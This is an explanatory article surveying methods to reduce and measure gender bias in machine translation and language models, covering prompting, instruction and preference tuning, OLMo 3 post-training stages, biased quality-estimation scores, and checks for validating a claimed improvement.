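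Asking the user about each person solves the consistency problem but takes the user's time. DeepL groups its questions so that users are not asked repeatedly about the same person, such as a lawyer who appears throughout a long text. Simon Lenz, an engineer on the project, calls this a balancing act.

Every added step also makes the user wait longer. Google's first design sent three translation requests for each neutral query. If 10% of queries are neutral, this adds 20% to the total number of requests, not counting the classifier. Early versions of DeepL's Clarify took 20 seconds to generate questions, and the released version takes about two. Two seconds is acceptable for someone translating a contract but not for live subtitles.

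Correcting gender after translation does not change the translation model. A rewriter that changes only gender can turn "She is a teacher" into "He is a teacher", but it cannot fix the word "teacher" when the model would have translated the same Italian job title as "professor" for a man. The model's default also remains wherever the correction does not run. For example, a company that translates its website automatically has nobody to choose between two versions or answer a question about gender, so it publishes whichever form the model produces.

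## Prompting and post-training large language models

Correcting translations one at a time doesn't change the model's default, and cleaning trillions of words of pretraining text is expensive. Manna and colleagues call it nearly impossible to ensure high-quality data at that scale. Developers of large language models therefore tend to leave the pretraining data as they are and shape the model's behaviour afterwards. They can add an instruction to the prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. They can also train the model further, either on requests paired with good answers (instruction tuning) or on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). The datasets for this further training are comparatively small. OLMo 3's instruction data, for example, contain about 2.1 million examples.

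### Asking for a gender form

The method that takes the fewest resources is to tell the model each person's gender. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) tried this with ChatGPT 3.5 and the largest Llama 2 model in *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*. A user translating "The secretary was angry with the boss" into Spanish would add "for secretary, use he/him; for boss, use she/her" in brackets.

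The table gives ChatGPT 3.5's accuracy without and with such an instruction. The first row covers sentences in which TED speakers refer to themselves. The other two rows cover sentences about one to three people whose gender the English does not specify.

| Correct gender forms (%) | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 54.0 → 96.5 | 56.7 → 95.3 | 51.9 → 94.4 |
| Other people, masculine requested | 88.9 → 98.8 | 88.9 → 96.4 | 94.8 → 98.2 |
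| Other people, feminine requested | 11.1 → 92.3 | 11.1 → 81.0 | 5.2 → 77.9 |

These percentages cover only the gendered words that a program could match to an expected masculine or feminine form, which were 64% to 77% of the gendered words in the prompted TED translations. Even so, the instruction did better than methods that needed training, such as fine-tuning a separate translation system for each gender, which had reached 86.9% for Spanish speakers.

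Feminine forms remained harder to obtain than masculine ones, especially when a sentence mentioned a man and a woman. In such sentences, accuracy for women was up to 24.2 percentage points lower than in sentences where both people had the same gender.

An instruction about one person's gender can also make a translation less accurate for another person. Lee and colleagues showed this on WinoMT, where each sentence mentions two people and a pronoun gives the gender of only one. When the prompt assigned the opposite gender to the other person, ChatGPT's Spanish accuracy for the person with the pronoun fell from 62.4% to 39.2%. It rose to 84.3% when the prompt gave both people's genders, so a user has to specify even the genders that the sentence already states.

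The same test exposed a weakness in the contrastive fine-tuning method that some of these researchers had published a year earlier. In Spanish, that method raised accuracy for the person the pronoun refers to from 72.0% to 91.2%, but the share of sentences in which the other person received a different gender fell from 34.0% to 3.0%. Much of that gain may therefore have come from giving everyone the pronoun's gender.

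### What extra context does

Such instructions are unnecessary if the surrounding text reveals the gender and the model uses it. *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?* (Gete and Etchegoyhen, 2024) tested this with translation systems that read one preceding sentence along with the sentence to be translated. It measured how often a system assigned a higher probability to the correct translation than to a version with the wrong gender.

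| Correct translation preferred (%) | German, without → with context | French, without → with context |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 92.0 → 91.5 | 92.6 → 96.4 |
| Women | 16.4 → 47.1 | 14.2 → 42.1 |
| Women in stereotypically female jobs | 17.3 → 56.0 | 21.3 → 49.3 |
| Women in stereotypically male jobs | 18.0 → 40.0 | 8.7 → 30.9 |

Context raised accuracy for women by about 30 points in both German and French, but the gain was larger for women in stereotypically female jobs than for other women. The gap between the two groups grew from almost nothing to 16 points in German and from 12.6 to 18.5 points in French. In relative terms, however, the French gap shrank, as women in stereotypically female jobs were 2.4 times as likely as other women to get the right form without context and 1.6 times as likely with it.

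Context with no clue to gender can increase gender bias. In parliamentary text translated from Basque into Spanish, adding a preceding sentence with no gender clue cut accuracy for feminine forms from 10% to 2% and raised it for masculine forms from 90% to 98%. When the researchers took the extra sentence from a TED talk instead, accuracy was 12% for feminine forms and 88% for masculine forms. They suggest that the political subject matter made the system favour masculine forms.

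These systems were small and read only one extra sentence, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in a language model that reads a whole report. The risk is still relevant to anyone who pastes in a long document from a male-dominated field and expects the added text to help.

### Instruction tuning on translation

Instruction tuning uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, but the text consists of requests and good answers. One example might contain the request "Translate the following text from English into Italian", a sentence about a librarian, and a correct Italian translation. The training text does not have to mention gender.

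Manna and colleagues measured its effect on three successive models: Llama 2, TowerBase (after additional pretraining) and TowerInstruct (after instruction tuning as well). Their main measure, minimal pair accuracy, uses pairs such as:

- The analyst consulted with the librarian because **she** knows a lot about books.
- The analyst consulted with the librarian because **he** knows a lot about books.

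A model gets credit only if it writes "la bibliotecaria" for the first and "il bibliotecario" for the second. One that translates every librarian as a woman and every mechanic as a man scores zero, although it gets half the individual sentences right. A model that picks a gender at random for each sentence, regardless of the pronoun, can average at most 25%, because the chance of getting both right is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing the feminine.

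The table compares the three models with mBART, an older translation model. The last row gives the default gender, which the researchers call prior bias, measured in the test that replaces "he" and "she" with "they".

| Measure (%) | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoMT accuracy for men | 80.8 | 78.4 | 72.9 | 83.2 |
| WinoMT accuracy for women | 23.3 | 22.6 | 52.0 | 46.5 |
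| Minimal pair accuracy | 13.1 | 12.3 | 36.7 | 38.5 |
| Masculine forms when gender is open | 85.3 | 85.6 | 75.2 | – |

Additional pretraining had almost no effect on how the model handled gender. Instruction tuning tripled minimal pair accuracy to 36.7%, which is more than a model that ignored the pronoun would score. It also more than doubled accuracy for women but lowered accuracy for men by 5.5 points. Part of that drop may be a measurement problem, because translations in which the software found no gender count as errors, and their share rose from 10.3% to 12.8%.

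The improvement also extended to jobs that the earlier models had treated as male. Of the pairs TowerBase got right, 77.4% involved stereotypically female jobs, and it never produced "la meccanica" for a female mechanic. TowerInstruct's correct pairs were split almost evenly between stereotypically female and male jobs.

The models' attention patterns may explain why the additional pretraining had so little visible effect. In Llama 2, one attention head gave 11% of its attention to "she" while the model wrote the job title. This rose to 17% in TowerBase and 19% in TowerInstruct. The link to the pronoun had strengthened before instruction tuning, but only the tuned model's output reflected it. This is a correlation, and Manna and colleagues could not determine which part of the tuning caused the improvement.

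Model size did not substitute for training on translation. mBART got slightly more pairs right than the larger TowerInstruct. TowerPlus, a newer translation-tuned model, does far better on such pairs but still defaults strongly to masculine forms.

### Preference training

Preference training shows the model two answers to the same request and rewards it for favouring one. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used it against gender bias in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. One of their examples describes parents choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, then asks who is a good preschool teacher. The preferred answer is "Not answerable". The rejected answer is "The female teacher" in one training pair and "The male teacher" in another.

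Other examples include a reason to choose one person, such as the male teacher having more experience and the female teacher having bad reviews. The preferred answer is then the person the text supports.

They used direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training. The penalty for each pair is

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, here 0.1, controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour.

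Suppose the model first gives "Not answerable" and "The female teacher" a probability of 0.3 each, which makes the penalty 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, the penalty falls to 0.59.

Paraschou and colleagues trained three models on 7,694 pairs made from 3,847 gender questions, then tested them on nine attributes, including age, religion and race. Average accuracy rose by 14.5% for Mistral 7B, 7.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Most of the gain came from questions in which the text supplied the answer. The researchers think the models had been too cautious about such questions before training. Mistral had also often failed to reply in the required format, so some of its gain does not reflect greater fairness.

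Results were worse on questions that the text did not answer. When these questions were about physical appearance, all three models became significantly less accurate, meaning that they more often picked a person without evidence. Llama also got worse on those about sexual orientation and disability. None of these losses were visible in the averages. One possible reason for them is that about half of the training questions rewarded naming a person, which may have made the models more likely to do so in general.

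Preference pairs can also teach a model to rewrite biased text. Cheng, Zan and colleagues (2025), in *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, started from Chinese sentences that people had edited to remove gender bias. The human edit was the preferred answer, and GPT-4 wrote the rejected one, which kept the bias, distorted the meaning, or did both.

Training a seven-billion-parameter model on these pairs raised its BLEU score against the human edits from 21.8 to 28.6, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 24.8. BLEU measures overlap with the edits, so it is only indirect evidence of reduced bias. When Cheng and colleagues used another team's debiasing pairs instead, the score reached only 22.3, which they attribute to a mismatch between those pairs and their task. If they are right, a developer would need new pairs for each kind of request.

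### OLMo 3 from pretraining to release

Most commercial developers publish only the finished model, so outsiders cannot see which stage of training changed its treatment of gender. OLMo 3's intermediate versions are public, and in October 2026 Gadhia and colleagues used them to compare four stages of one seven-billion-parameter model: the pretrained base and the versions after instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. They had each version write stories about workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university education. The prompts stated the worker's gender for half of the 19,200 stories and left it to the model for the rest.

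When the model had to choose a character's gender, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The increase after instruction tuning is the best established, because the margins of error of the three later versions overlap widely. Even that increase may partly reflect wording, since the base model needed a differently phrased prompt. In nearly all of 84 occupations, the base model already made a larger share of characters female than the share of women in that occupation in the US, so post-training increased an existing tendency.

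Odds ratios can make such a shift look more even than it is. The table shows what the published ratios would mean if half of the base model's artists were women.

| Occupation | Women, base model (%) | Women, final model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 89 | 96 |
| Artist | 50 | 76 |
| Engineer | 19 | 42 |
| Mechanic | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Carpenter | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The researchers calculated that the final model would write about many more female engineers, but that nearly every secretary would still be a woman and nearly every carpenter a man. The calculation applies the same multiplier to every occupation, so it cannot prove by itself that the stereotypes persisted. The researchers' direct counts support the same conclusion, because male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to have female characters.

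The instruction data cannot explain the increase, because female words outnumber male ones by only 7.7% and most mentions of the 15 occupations are male. A developer who had balanced both counts would have had little reason to expect it.

Post-training also changed how the model portrayed people whose gender the prompt had stated. In the base model, stories about women were more varied in content than stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Instruction tuning made stories about men much more varied and stories about women only slightly more varied, which left the women's stories about half a standard deviation less varied than the men's. The difference was about as large in the final model. It did not appear when the model had chosen the gender itself. Counting female characters would have shown a large increase but not the loss of relative variety.

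### Errors in both directions

Other models share OLMo 3's lean towards female workers. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, cite an earlier study in which ten models over-represented women across occupations. This looks like overcorrection, but models still show a strong masculine default on other tasks.

Chatbots can default to the masculine when answering ordinary requests in French. In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2026) gave general requests to six models from 2024 and early 2025 and measured how often the answers contained masculine generics, such as "un athlète" for an athlete of any gender in "Un athlète doit s'entrainer régulièrement" (an athlete must train regularly). Masculine generics appeared in 27.57% of answers when the request contained none, and in 78.55% when the request contained them.

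The first figure understates how often the models default to masculine generics, because many answers mention no people. Of those that did, 69% to 76% contained a masculine generic. People who answered similar requests used them about as often, so the models were reproducing common French usage more than exaggerating it. The wording of the request also affected the answers, with masculine generics making up 77% to 80% of all words for people when the request contained some, compared with 54% to 59% when it had none.

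Doyen and Todirascu cite a 2026 German study in which a strict instruction to use gender-neutral language substantially increased neutral and mixed forms. Without such an instruction, the French models used inclusive forms such as "il ou elle" (he or she) for fewer than 1% of the people they mentioned.

The imbalance is greater in stories about animals. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models finish 23,800 short stories in which an animal such as a bear or a rabbit says it must go somewhere. They checked which pronouns each model used for the animal and compared the results with 1,327 stories completed by people. The table shows the results for five of the models.

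| Storyteller | Feminine (%) | Masculine (%) | "It", "they" or no pronoun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.4 | 39.8 | 46.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8 | 34.3 | 62.0 |
| OLMo 3 | 3.2 | 11.5 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 2.8 | 40.2 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8 | 65.2 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.7 | 62.7 | 35.6 |

Across all six models, 2.2% of the animals were female, about a sixth of the share in the human stories. People were given only a river setting, so the fairest comparison uses only the models' river stories. In those, 2.8% of the animals were female and 31.6% were male. The female share was just over a fifth of the human share, while the male share was four fifths of it.

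Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, told UW News (*AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories*, 2026) that her team suspects developers use neutral wording to avoid gender bias. The study did not test any model before post-training, so it cannot confirm this, and English speakers commonly call animals "it" anyway. The study does show that a high share of neutral answers can coexist with a severe imbalance in the rest.

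Bolzoni and Capraro, at the University of Milan-Bicocca, tested ten models from nine companies and found that the direction of gender bias varied between them. They showed each model phrases in the style of a schoolchild, such as one about a favourite doll or a Superman figure, and asked it to imagine the writer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 attributed stereotypically masculine phrases to girls more often than they attributed stereotypically feminine phrases to boys. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the opposite, and the other five showed no significant difference. The Claude result was no longer significant when three control phrases that stated the writer's gender were excluded.

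In a second task, the models rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to abuse a person to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Six of the ten rated abuse as more acceptable when the victim was a man. GPT-5.5's ratings averaged 6.10 for a man and 1.04 for a woman, while Claude Fable 5's averages differed by 0.27 points. Two models always answered 1, and another always answered 7.

The models may have learned to treat men more harshly from human writing rather than from post-training. Bolzoni and Capraro point to experiments in which people were also more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman. They could not determine why the models differ, because the companies keep their data and training methods secret.

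### Whether post-training removes bias, hides it or moves it

Post-training does not appear to have removed gender bias from OLMo 3 across tasks. Two teams tested seven-billion-parameter versions of the model. In stories about workers, post-training made female characters more likely. In stories about animals, 78% of the characters that the post-trained model gave a gender were male. The prompts differed, and the stories about workers explicitly invited the model to fill in a gender. But if post-training had removed the model's association between gender and social role, the improvement should have carried over from one task to the other despite that difference.

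The best evidence of a real improvement comes from the Italian sentence pairs, because a model has to use the pronoun to get most of them right and cannot succeed just by using feminine forms more often. This shows that the model makes better use of gender cues in the source, but not what it does without them. When the source did not indicate gender, TowerInstruct still used masculine forms three times out of four.

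"Hiding" is a fair description when a model gives acceptable answers to familiar questions but the old associations still affect its other answers. Paraschou and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that models trained to be unbiased still formed biased associations when tested indirectly. Neutral wording is harder to judge because it is sometimes right. "Not answerable" is the correct reply about the preschool teachers, and "they" can be a faithful translation of a neutral pronoun. But in fiction, where any gender would be acceptable, Finkley and colleagues object that neutrality can erase women. They want developers to distribute genders more evenly among characters instead of avoiding gender.

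Bias can also shift from one behaviour to another. The preference-trained models did worse on questions about appearance, and after post-training OLMo 3 generated less varied stories about women than about men. Editing a model's activations had similar side effects in earlier experiments, so the problem is not specific to post-training. Because of these side effects, developers cannot judge post-training only by the behaviour it targeted.

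Pretraining data still limit what later training can do. Manna and colleagues cite research suggesting that post-training mostly strengthens what a model has already learned. None of the six French models used newer pronouns such as "iel", a counterpart of singular "they", except when explaining them. Doyen and Todirascu think this is because the training text contains so few of them. A developer who wants such forms would have to supply many examples or ask for them in every prompt.

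Post-training scales well because the work it requires depends on the number of behaviours to correct and hardly at all on the size of the pretraining corpus. But developers have to repeat that work for each new model, and newer models are not always less biased. OpenAI's GPT-4o made 40.2% of its animal characters male, while the company's later GPT-5.1 made 65.2% male.

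## Testing whether a correction worked

Developers have to test a correction each time they apply it to a new model, and published results are of limited help in choosing a method. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed 133 papers and found no clearly best method among the 51 proposed corrections, partly because researchers test their methods on different kinds of sentences, often in only a few languages.

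| What the paper does | Papers out of 133 |
|---|---|
| Studies English–German | 58 |
| Studies English–French | 47 |
| Studies English–Spanish | 46 |
| Treats gender as binary | 105 |
| Works on single sentences | 118 |
| Uses human evaluation | 40 |

Outside the 25 most studied language pairs, each pair appears in only one or two papers. Human evaluation usually meant experts checking translations, and only 12 papers surveyed people the bias might affect. Few results apply directly to a task such as translating long Polish contracts.

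### What template tests miss

WinoMT is popular partly because it needs no reference translations, so researchers can extend it to a new target language with little work. But all its sentences pair job titles with a pronoun. In real text, a phrase such as "my mother" or an earlier sentence may instead indicate a person's gender, and that gender may affect adjectives and verbs as well as job titles. Savoldi and colleagues also note that sentences like WinoMT's can have more than one reading, although only one counts as correct.

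*Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) reports that rewording test templates without much changing their meaning changed the measured bias considerably in four language tasks, and not always in the same direction. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) calls contrived tests of this kind "trick tests" and compares them with realistic uses of language models. Even the realistic tests were largely uncorrelated with each other, so a good result in one use is weak evidence of a good result in another.

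### Natural and ambiguous sentences

*MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) is a test built from Wikipedia sentences that reveal a person's gender. Annotators wrote a version of each sentence with the opposite gender, and professional translators translated both versions from English into eight languages. One sentence is about a woman "permanently scarred by dour nuns", and its counterpart is about a man and "dour monks". The French translation must change "éduquée" (educated) to "éduqué" and "traumatisée" (scarred) to "traumatisé", although neither word is a job title.

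The scoring program lists the words that appear only in the reference translation with the wrong gender. A translation fails if it contains any of these words, and a pair counts as correct only if both versions pass. This rule can miss errors. If the references use "Lehrer" and "Lehrerin" for a teacher, a system that calls a woman "Dozent" (a male lecturer) may pass because "Dozent" is in neither reference.

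Currey and colleagues also found that three commercial systems translated sentences about men much better than the same sentences about women in seven of the eight languages. The gap averaged 9.6 BLEU points across all eight, and a check of job titles would miss it. Wrong gender forms account for some of the gap, but a German speaker who checked the most uneven pairs found that most also differed in parts unrelated to gender. In one research system's output, "I wanted my father back" became "I wanted my father", while the version about a mother became "I took care of my mother".

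In a second part of the test, only a preceding sentence reveals the gender. Adding training data selected for gender raised accuracy on the first part from 63.0% to 72.0% in French and from 79.7% to 87.0% in Russian. But on the second part, accuracy fell by 0.2 points in French and 0.8 in Russian. These systems translated without the preceding sentence, so any score above 50% came from guessing, and Currey and colleagues suggest that the drop may mean less stereotyping.

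Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, wrote 510 English sentences that never state whether a person is a man or a woman, such as "The clever assistant finished the work." No single gender is correct, so the test measures which forms a system uses by default. Two translation services and two language models used masculine forms for an average of 67% of the sentences in German, 72% in Greek and 74% in Spanish. Most Dutch translations were neutral, because most Dutch job titles apply to both men and women.

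When the researchers changed "the work" to "their work", neutral translations remained rare in Greek, German and Spanish. In German, DeepL and Google Translate sometimes translated the singular "firefighter" as a plural. But all these test sentences closely resemble the template that Saunders and Byrne used for fine-tuning, so a system fine-tuned on it would have been trained on nearly identical sentences.

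| Test | Example | Correct answer | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoMT | The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation. | Female doctor | Wrong gender in words other than the job title |
| MT-GenEval | A woman "permanently scarred by dour nuns" | Feminine forms | Giving everyone in a sentence the same gender |
| GENDEROUS | The clever assistant finished the work. | No single gender | Ignoring a gender that the source states |

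MT-GenEval misses the error listed in its row because its sentences never mention both men and women. Systems fine-tuned on the one-person template often make that error, so a developer needs more than one test.

### The cost of testing many languages

Extending a natural test to more languages requires translators, but the cost is manageable. The main part of MT-GenEval has 300 pairs of sentences. If each sentence has 24 words, and translators charge €0.09 a word for new translations and 35% of that to edit them into the other gender, the set would cost about €875 per language, or €87,500 for a hundred languages. These figures exclude quality checks.

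Basque pronouns don't reveal gender, so a Basque version of WinoMT has no correct answers to check translations against. Murillo and colleagues instead compared the translations with employment statistics. They also built FLORES+Gender, which tests whether the quality of translation into Basque depends on the gender forms in the Spanish or English source.

Checking the translations takes more work over time because it must be repeated for every new version of a system. At half a minute per translation, checking 600 translations in each of 100 languages would take 500 hours. Programs that look for expected words are fast, but Lee and colleagues found that these programs left at least 20% of the samples in each test unevaluated.

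Lee and colleagues therefore proposed using a language model as the judge. How well this works depends on the language. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on whether a translation was gender-neutral for 96% of Spanish outputs and 89% of German and Greek ones. Hackenbuchner and colleagues found that GPT-4o's agreement with people averaged a kappa of 0.69 in Spanish but only 0.14 in Dutch, where it labelled many neutral job titles as masculine.

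A model that judges gender correctly 89% of the time can understate an improvement. If it errs equally often in both directions, a true gain of five points will look like 3.9 points (5 × (1 − 2 × 0.11)). If it errs more often for one gender, it can show a gain that doesn't exist. Newer models may judge better, but a developer needs some human labels in every language to find out.

### Gender bias in automatic quality scores

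Developers also use quality estimation, in which a model scores a translation by comparing it with the source, without a human reference. Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested 11 such scores on translations from English into eight languages. They took pairs of human translations that differed only in gender and removed the context that revealed it, so both versions were equally valid. They then computed

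score of the feminine translation / score of the masculine translation

which should equal 1. Most scores were significantly lower for feminine translations in most languages, and gender-neutral translations usually scored lower than gendered ones.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, measured the same ratio for newer scores and tested a correction.

| Quality score | Spanish | French | Italian | German |
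|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.994 |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 0.940 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 0.991 |
| MetricX 24 XL | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| CometKiwi 22 with FairQE | 0.995 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.999 |

A ratio near 1 can also mean that a score doesn't respond to gender. When Zaranis and colleagues used the language model Mistral 7B to score translations, its ratio was 0.996. But when the source stated the gender, Mistral failed to score the correct translation higher in 74% of cases, often because it gave both versions the same score. CometKiwi 22 failed in only 11% of cases, but 1.7 times as often for women as for men.

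Filandrianos, Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025), in *GAMBIT+*, extended the comparison to 33 language pairs, with sources in English, Finnish and Turkish. One source text describes a professor giving a lecture, and its two Italian translations use "Il Professore" and "La Professoressa". All ten scores they compared differed significantly between the masculine and feminine versions. Masculine forms had the largest scoring advantage for jobs such as ships' engineer and plumber. Feminine forms scored higher for models, childcare workers and midwives, but by a smaller margin.

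The size of these gaps is harder to establish. Filandrianos and colleagues express each gap as a percentage of the score's range, but for one score the average gap is 104% of that range. That would be impossible if the range covered all the individual translations, so the percentages probably overstate the bias. In absolute terms, the average gap for CometKiwi 22 was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

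Small gaps matter when developers use the scores to filter training data. Zaranis and colleagues found that a typical cutoff of 0.8 would keep 75% of masculine Italian translations but only 63% of the equivalent feminine ones. At those rates, filtering a corpus with 750 masculine and 250 feminine mentions of doctors would leave about 562 and 158, lowering the feminine share from 25% to 22%. The filter would remove some of the feminine examples a developer had just added, even if they were good translations.

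Developers also use these scores to choose among candidate translations. When Zaranis and colleagues did this with 50 candidates per sentence, CometKiwi 22 slightly widened the gap between masculine and feminine outputs, from 45.7 to 46.8 on their measure. A larger version, CometKiwi 23 XXL, narrowed it to 43.5, although it had favoured masculine forms more strongly in the direct comparison. The translation model's masculine default affected the gap far more than the choice of score did.

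FairQE corrects a score by having a language model write versions of the translation with other genders and then judge the quality itself. The final score is

w × (language model's score) + (1 − w) × (original score), where w = B/(1 + B)

For sentences that leave gender open, B is five times the gap between the versions' highest and lowest original scores. A gap of 0.02 makes B equal to 0.1 and w about 9%, so the original score still dominates. This may be why the French ratio rose only from 0.978 to 0.986. The method uses up to four language-model calls per translation, so a corpus of 17.2 million sentence pairs could need nearly 69 million calls.

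### What errors cost the people who correct them

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured the work that gender errors cause. They had 74 professional translators and 14 high-school students edit Google Translate's translations from English into Italian, Spanish or German. For each translation in six sets of 250 sentences, one participant edited it into the feminine and a different participant edited it into the masculine.

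| Average for 250 sentences | Feminine | Masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Editing time | 2 h 27 min | 1 h 8 min |
| Edits per 100 words | 12.7 | 4.0 |
| Sentences changed | 221 | 64 |

Feminine versions took more than twice as long to edit and needed three times as many edits. Even when the English stated the gender, feminine versions took 36% longer in Italian. The time comparison is somewhat exaggerated, because sentences that needed no changes were counted as taking no time, even though someone had to read them. If reading each one took ten seconds, the feminine versions would take about 1.5 times as long overall.

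The researchers estimated the cost for Italian using a price scheme based on the amount of editing. The feminine versions would cost €202.63 and the masculine ones €177.30, a difference of 14%. This difference is sensitive to the scheme because the rate rises at ten edits per 100 words, and the feminine versions averaged 10.9. With a fixed price per word, both would cost €177.30 and the translator would do the extra editing unpaid.

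Automatic bias scores barely reflected this effort. For each sentence, Savoldi and colleagues compared the gap in editing effort with the gap between BLEU scores against feminine and masculine references. The correlation was −0.19 for edits and −0.18 for time, where −1 would be a perfect match. The BLEU gap explained less than 4% of the variation in edits. Since the study used only one translation system, it doesn't show whether these scores would also misrank different systems.

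### Checking a five-point gain

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an English–German system on short sentences about people's jobs and reports that its WinoMT accuracy rose from 60% to 65%. That is 194 more correct sentences, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But accuracy on sentences about men could still have fallen. In this invented breakdown, neither version gets any of the 240 neutral sentences right.

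| Correct translations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Men (1,826 sentences) | 1,600 (87.6%) | 1,420 (77.8%) |
| Women (1,822 sentences) | 733 (40.2%) | 1,107 (60.8%) |
| All 3,888 sentences | 2,333 (60.0%) | 2,527 (65.0%) |

The developer should make six checks before accepting the gain:

1. Test sentences unlike the training template. Fine-tuning on the 388 template sentences raised German accuracy about five times as much on WinoMT as on MT-GenEval. At that ratio, a five-point gain would shrink to one point. MT-GenEval's 300 pairs are too few to confirm a gain that small, since a score of 70% has a standard error of 2.6 points. The developer should also check the second person in each WinoMT sentence, in case the system now gives everyone the pronoun's gender.
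2. Measure minimal pair accuracy. If the accuracies in the table also held for pairs differing only in "he" or "she", the system would have got both right in 28% to 40% of pairs before and 39% to 61% afterwards. The ranges overlap, so the WinoMT totals can't show whether this measure improved.
3. Look at the masculine losses. The system now gets 374 more women right and 180 more men wrong. If most of those men are nurses and secretaries, it has partly replaced a masculine default with a stereotype. WinoMT's separate sets of 1,584 stereotypical and 1,584 non-stereotypical sentences, which Manna and colleagues describe, can show this, provided the developer reports men and women separately.
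4. Check general quality on ordinary text, and compare BLEU for sentences about women and about men. Quality estimation can mislead here. If the correction changes 40% of ambiguous translations from masculine to feminine, the ratios for CometKiwi 23 XL imply that the average score will fall by about 0.4% in German and 4% in French, even if the translations are equally good.
5. Test every language the system supports. Fine-tuning a multilingual system on the German template sentences helped other languages little more than a third as much. At that ratio, five points in German would mean about two points elsewhere.
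6. Measure human effort. Translators can edit samples from the old and new systems into both genders, without knowing which system produced them. Suppose feminine versions go from 12.7 edits per 100 words to 10, and masculine ones from 4 to 5. If users need both equally often, the average falls from 8.4 to 7.5, so the correction saves work overall despite the masculine losses.
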